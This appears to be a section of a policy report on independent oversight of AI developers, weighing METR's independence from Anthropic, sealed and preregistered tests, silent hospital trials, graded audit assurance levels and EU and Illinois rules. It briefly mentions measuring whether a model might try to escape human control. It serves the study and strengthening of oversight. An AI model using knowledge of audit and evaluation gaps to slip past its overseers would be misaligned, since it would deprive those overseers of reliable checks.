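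METR designs and runs its own tests, but the developer controls access to unreleased models. METR discloses the terms it works under. It did the Mythos evaluations under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. For its November assessment of Anthropic's research, the terms let METR see confidential material and warn readers which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

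In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". The essay responds to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed evaluators such as METR in AI companies. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR itself says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

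METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses money from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

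Finally, METR has no legal power over Anthropic. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The funding argument is the weakest of these. Any tester has to run the models somehow, and a grant that has passed through two other organisations gives Anthropic little control. Adan and colleagues similarly treat grants from charities as resources that the evaluator controls, and credits from a technology company as only partly so. The objections about staffing and legal power are much stronger. METR is evidently willing to criticise Anthropic, since it has published findings that embarrassed the company, including the miscounted answer in the staff survey. But it can't make Anthropic change anything, and nobody outside can tell whether friendship has softened a particular judgement.

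In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not intend to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop good evaluation methods that anyone could use.

The terms have improved since Gyges wrote in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the details. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has given up its veto over publication but can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs. METR may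 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

This removes one of the main reasons to distrust METR's published reviews, but it doesn't address the objection about staff numbers. Six people are about a sixth of METR's staff, and they can look closely at only a small part of what Anthropic does.

Other evaluators take money from the company they evaluate. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to embed evaluators. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a pooled scheme, several companies pay into a common fund and somebody else chooses the evaluator, so the evaluator doesn't lose its client by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms,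 so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people be required to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

### Dividing the data and sealing the test

Independent testers can expose a gap, but developers can do a good deal to prevent one. The gap narrows if the system performs better in new conditions or if the developer's own score becomes more realistic.

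Holding out whole machines or hospitals from training makes the test score more realistic. One of Vieira and colleagues' networks scored almost perfectly on bearings it had seen in training but did little better than chance on new ones. A developer who sees the lower score can look for a better method before a customer discovers the problem. But the held-out machines need to differ from the training machines as much as the customer's will, and another bearing on the same rig probably doesn't differ enough.

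A sealed test set prevents developers from choosing the model that happens to do best on the final questions, especially if each developer gets only one try. The DCASE competitions show its value, since most teams did worse on the machines in the sealed set than their development scores suggested.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, but a developer whose model fails a secret test can't read the questions. The organiser could let an independent reviewer inspect the questions, or publish them once the test is over and write new ones for the next round.

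### Preregistration and published settings

Preregistration can keep a company that tests at ten hospitals from publishing only the best three results, which neither of the other two methods prevents. Before the test, the tester publicly commits to a list of sites, the outcome definition, the exclusions and the main measure. Readers will then notice if results from seven of the ten hospitals never appear.

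There is less evidence that preregistration narrows the gap for AI systems. CAISI fixed its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, but its list could still have suited some models better than others. A company can also run a test privately and register it only after seeing the result. Testing on sealed data that nobody has seen, or on patients who have not yet arrived, makes this much harder.

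TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard published in 2024, sets out what medical studies of prediction models should disclose. Its 27-item checklist includes where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, who paid for the study, and whether the researchers registered it and shared their code. A checklist can help outsiders repeat the work and see why two scores differ, though it can't make a model more accurate or a test less biased.

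For language models, the prompt, harness and token limit are among the most important things to disclose. There is fairly good evidence that disclosing them helps, since CAISI could reproduce some of GLM-5.2's published scores by using the settings its developer recommended. Testers should also disclose their own settings and any changes to them. When METR moved its tests to new software and added tasks, it announced the change and retested models on the new version so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

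### Silent trials at each site

Each hospital or factory needs its own test, however carefully the developer has tested the system, because conditions may differ between sites. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but staff don't see its output. This reveals inputs that won't be available in time, as well as differences in patients, equipment and record-keeping. Because staff don't see the alarms, they can't respond to one and prevent the event that would have shown it was correct. The site can use the results to choose its own alarm threshold, which matters because the right threshold for Epic's second sepsis model varied widely between health systems.

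The length of the trial depends mainly on how many real cases occur. At a hospital where 5% of visits involve sepsis, 2,000 visits would include about 100 cases. With a measured AUROC of 0.75, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish a good model from a useless one, but not to detect the 0.05 loss typical of medical models at new sites. Halving the margin would take about 8,000 visits. A small hospital might need years to reach that number, and would do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals. A factory with five breakdowns a year would need even longer to record enough cases.

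Silent trials of Epic's second sepsis model gave good results, but they can't separate the benefit of local tuning from that of the redesign. A silent trial also can't show whether a system helps patients, because nurses may ignore its alarms or may already have noticed the problem. To measure the benefit, a hospital would have to switch the alarms on for randomly chosen wards or patients and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

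### Audits with deep access

An AI company's risk report makes many claims about the company as well as the model, such as whether its safeguards are running, who can get around them, and how it decides that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would examine all of this, and they define four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues judged this to be the highest level anyone had reached by January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word, and look at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out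 serious deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make them so.

METR's evaluations of the Mythos models relied heavily on Anthropic's own figures and look like AAL-1. METR's new employee-like access could support something closer to AAL-2.

These levels measure something different from the access levels AL1 to AL3. An evaluator might have complete access to a model (AL3) and still have to take the company's word for everything else. For example, even a perfect test of Anthropic's model would not have revealed that its classifiers were off on the contractors' platforms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor settings automatically, which might have exposed that fault within days, and to withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change.

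There is little direct evidence yet that deep audits work. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest they can, since the reviews revealed the company's private estimate of its speed-up. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the matter.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. A financial auditor checks accounts against established rules. But AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that a wider group can work out what the standards should be.

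Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that some evidence has to stay secret and that publishing the rest is not enough. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can publish its test methods and results while auditors examine the confidential material. They conflict when the most informative evidence is confidential, as it was in METR's November assessment.

### What the law requires

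In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not have the force of law, and companies can choose evaluators they like.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. Signatories must give outside evaluators of the riskiest models "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

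The Code is much vaguer about access to the model. Access may be appropriate if it meets "best practice", "the state of the art" or a more innovative standard, but the Code doesn't define these. Charnock and colleagues believe the three standards correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If so, a company could meet the lowest standard by letting evaluators send prompts and telling them very little. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, half the 20 days in the Code. This doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days apply to most evaluations rather than all, and other evaluators may have had longer.

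An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of advanced AI to have annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits suit company accounts better than AI models. METR published its summaries on Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. At that pace, a company could release about five new versions between audits, with only its own tests to show that they were safe.
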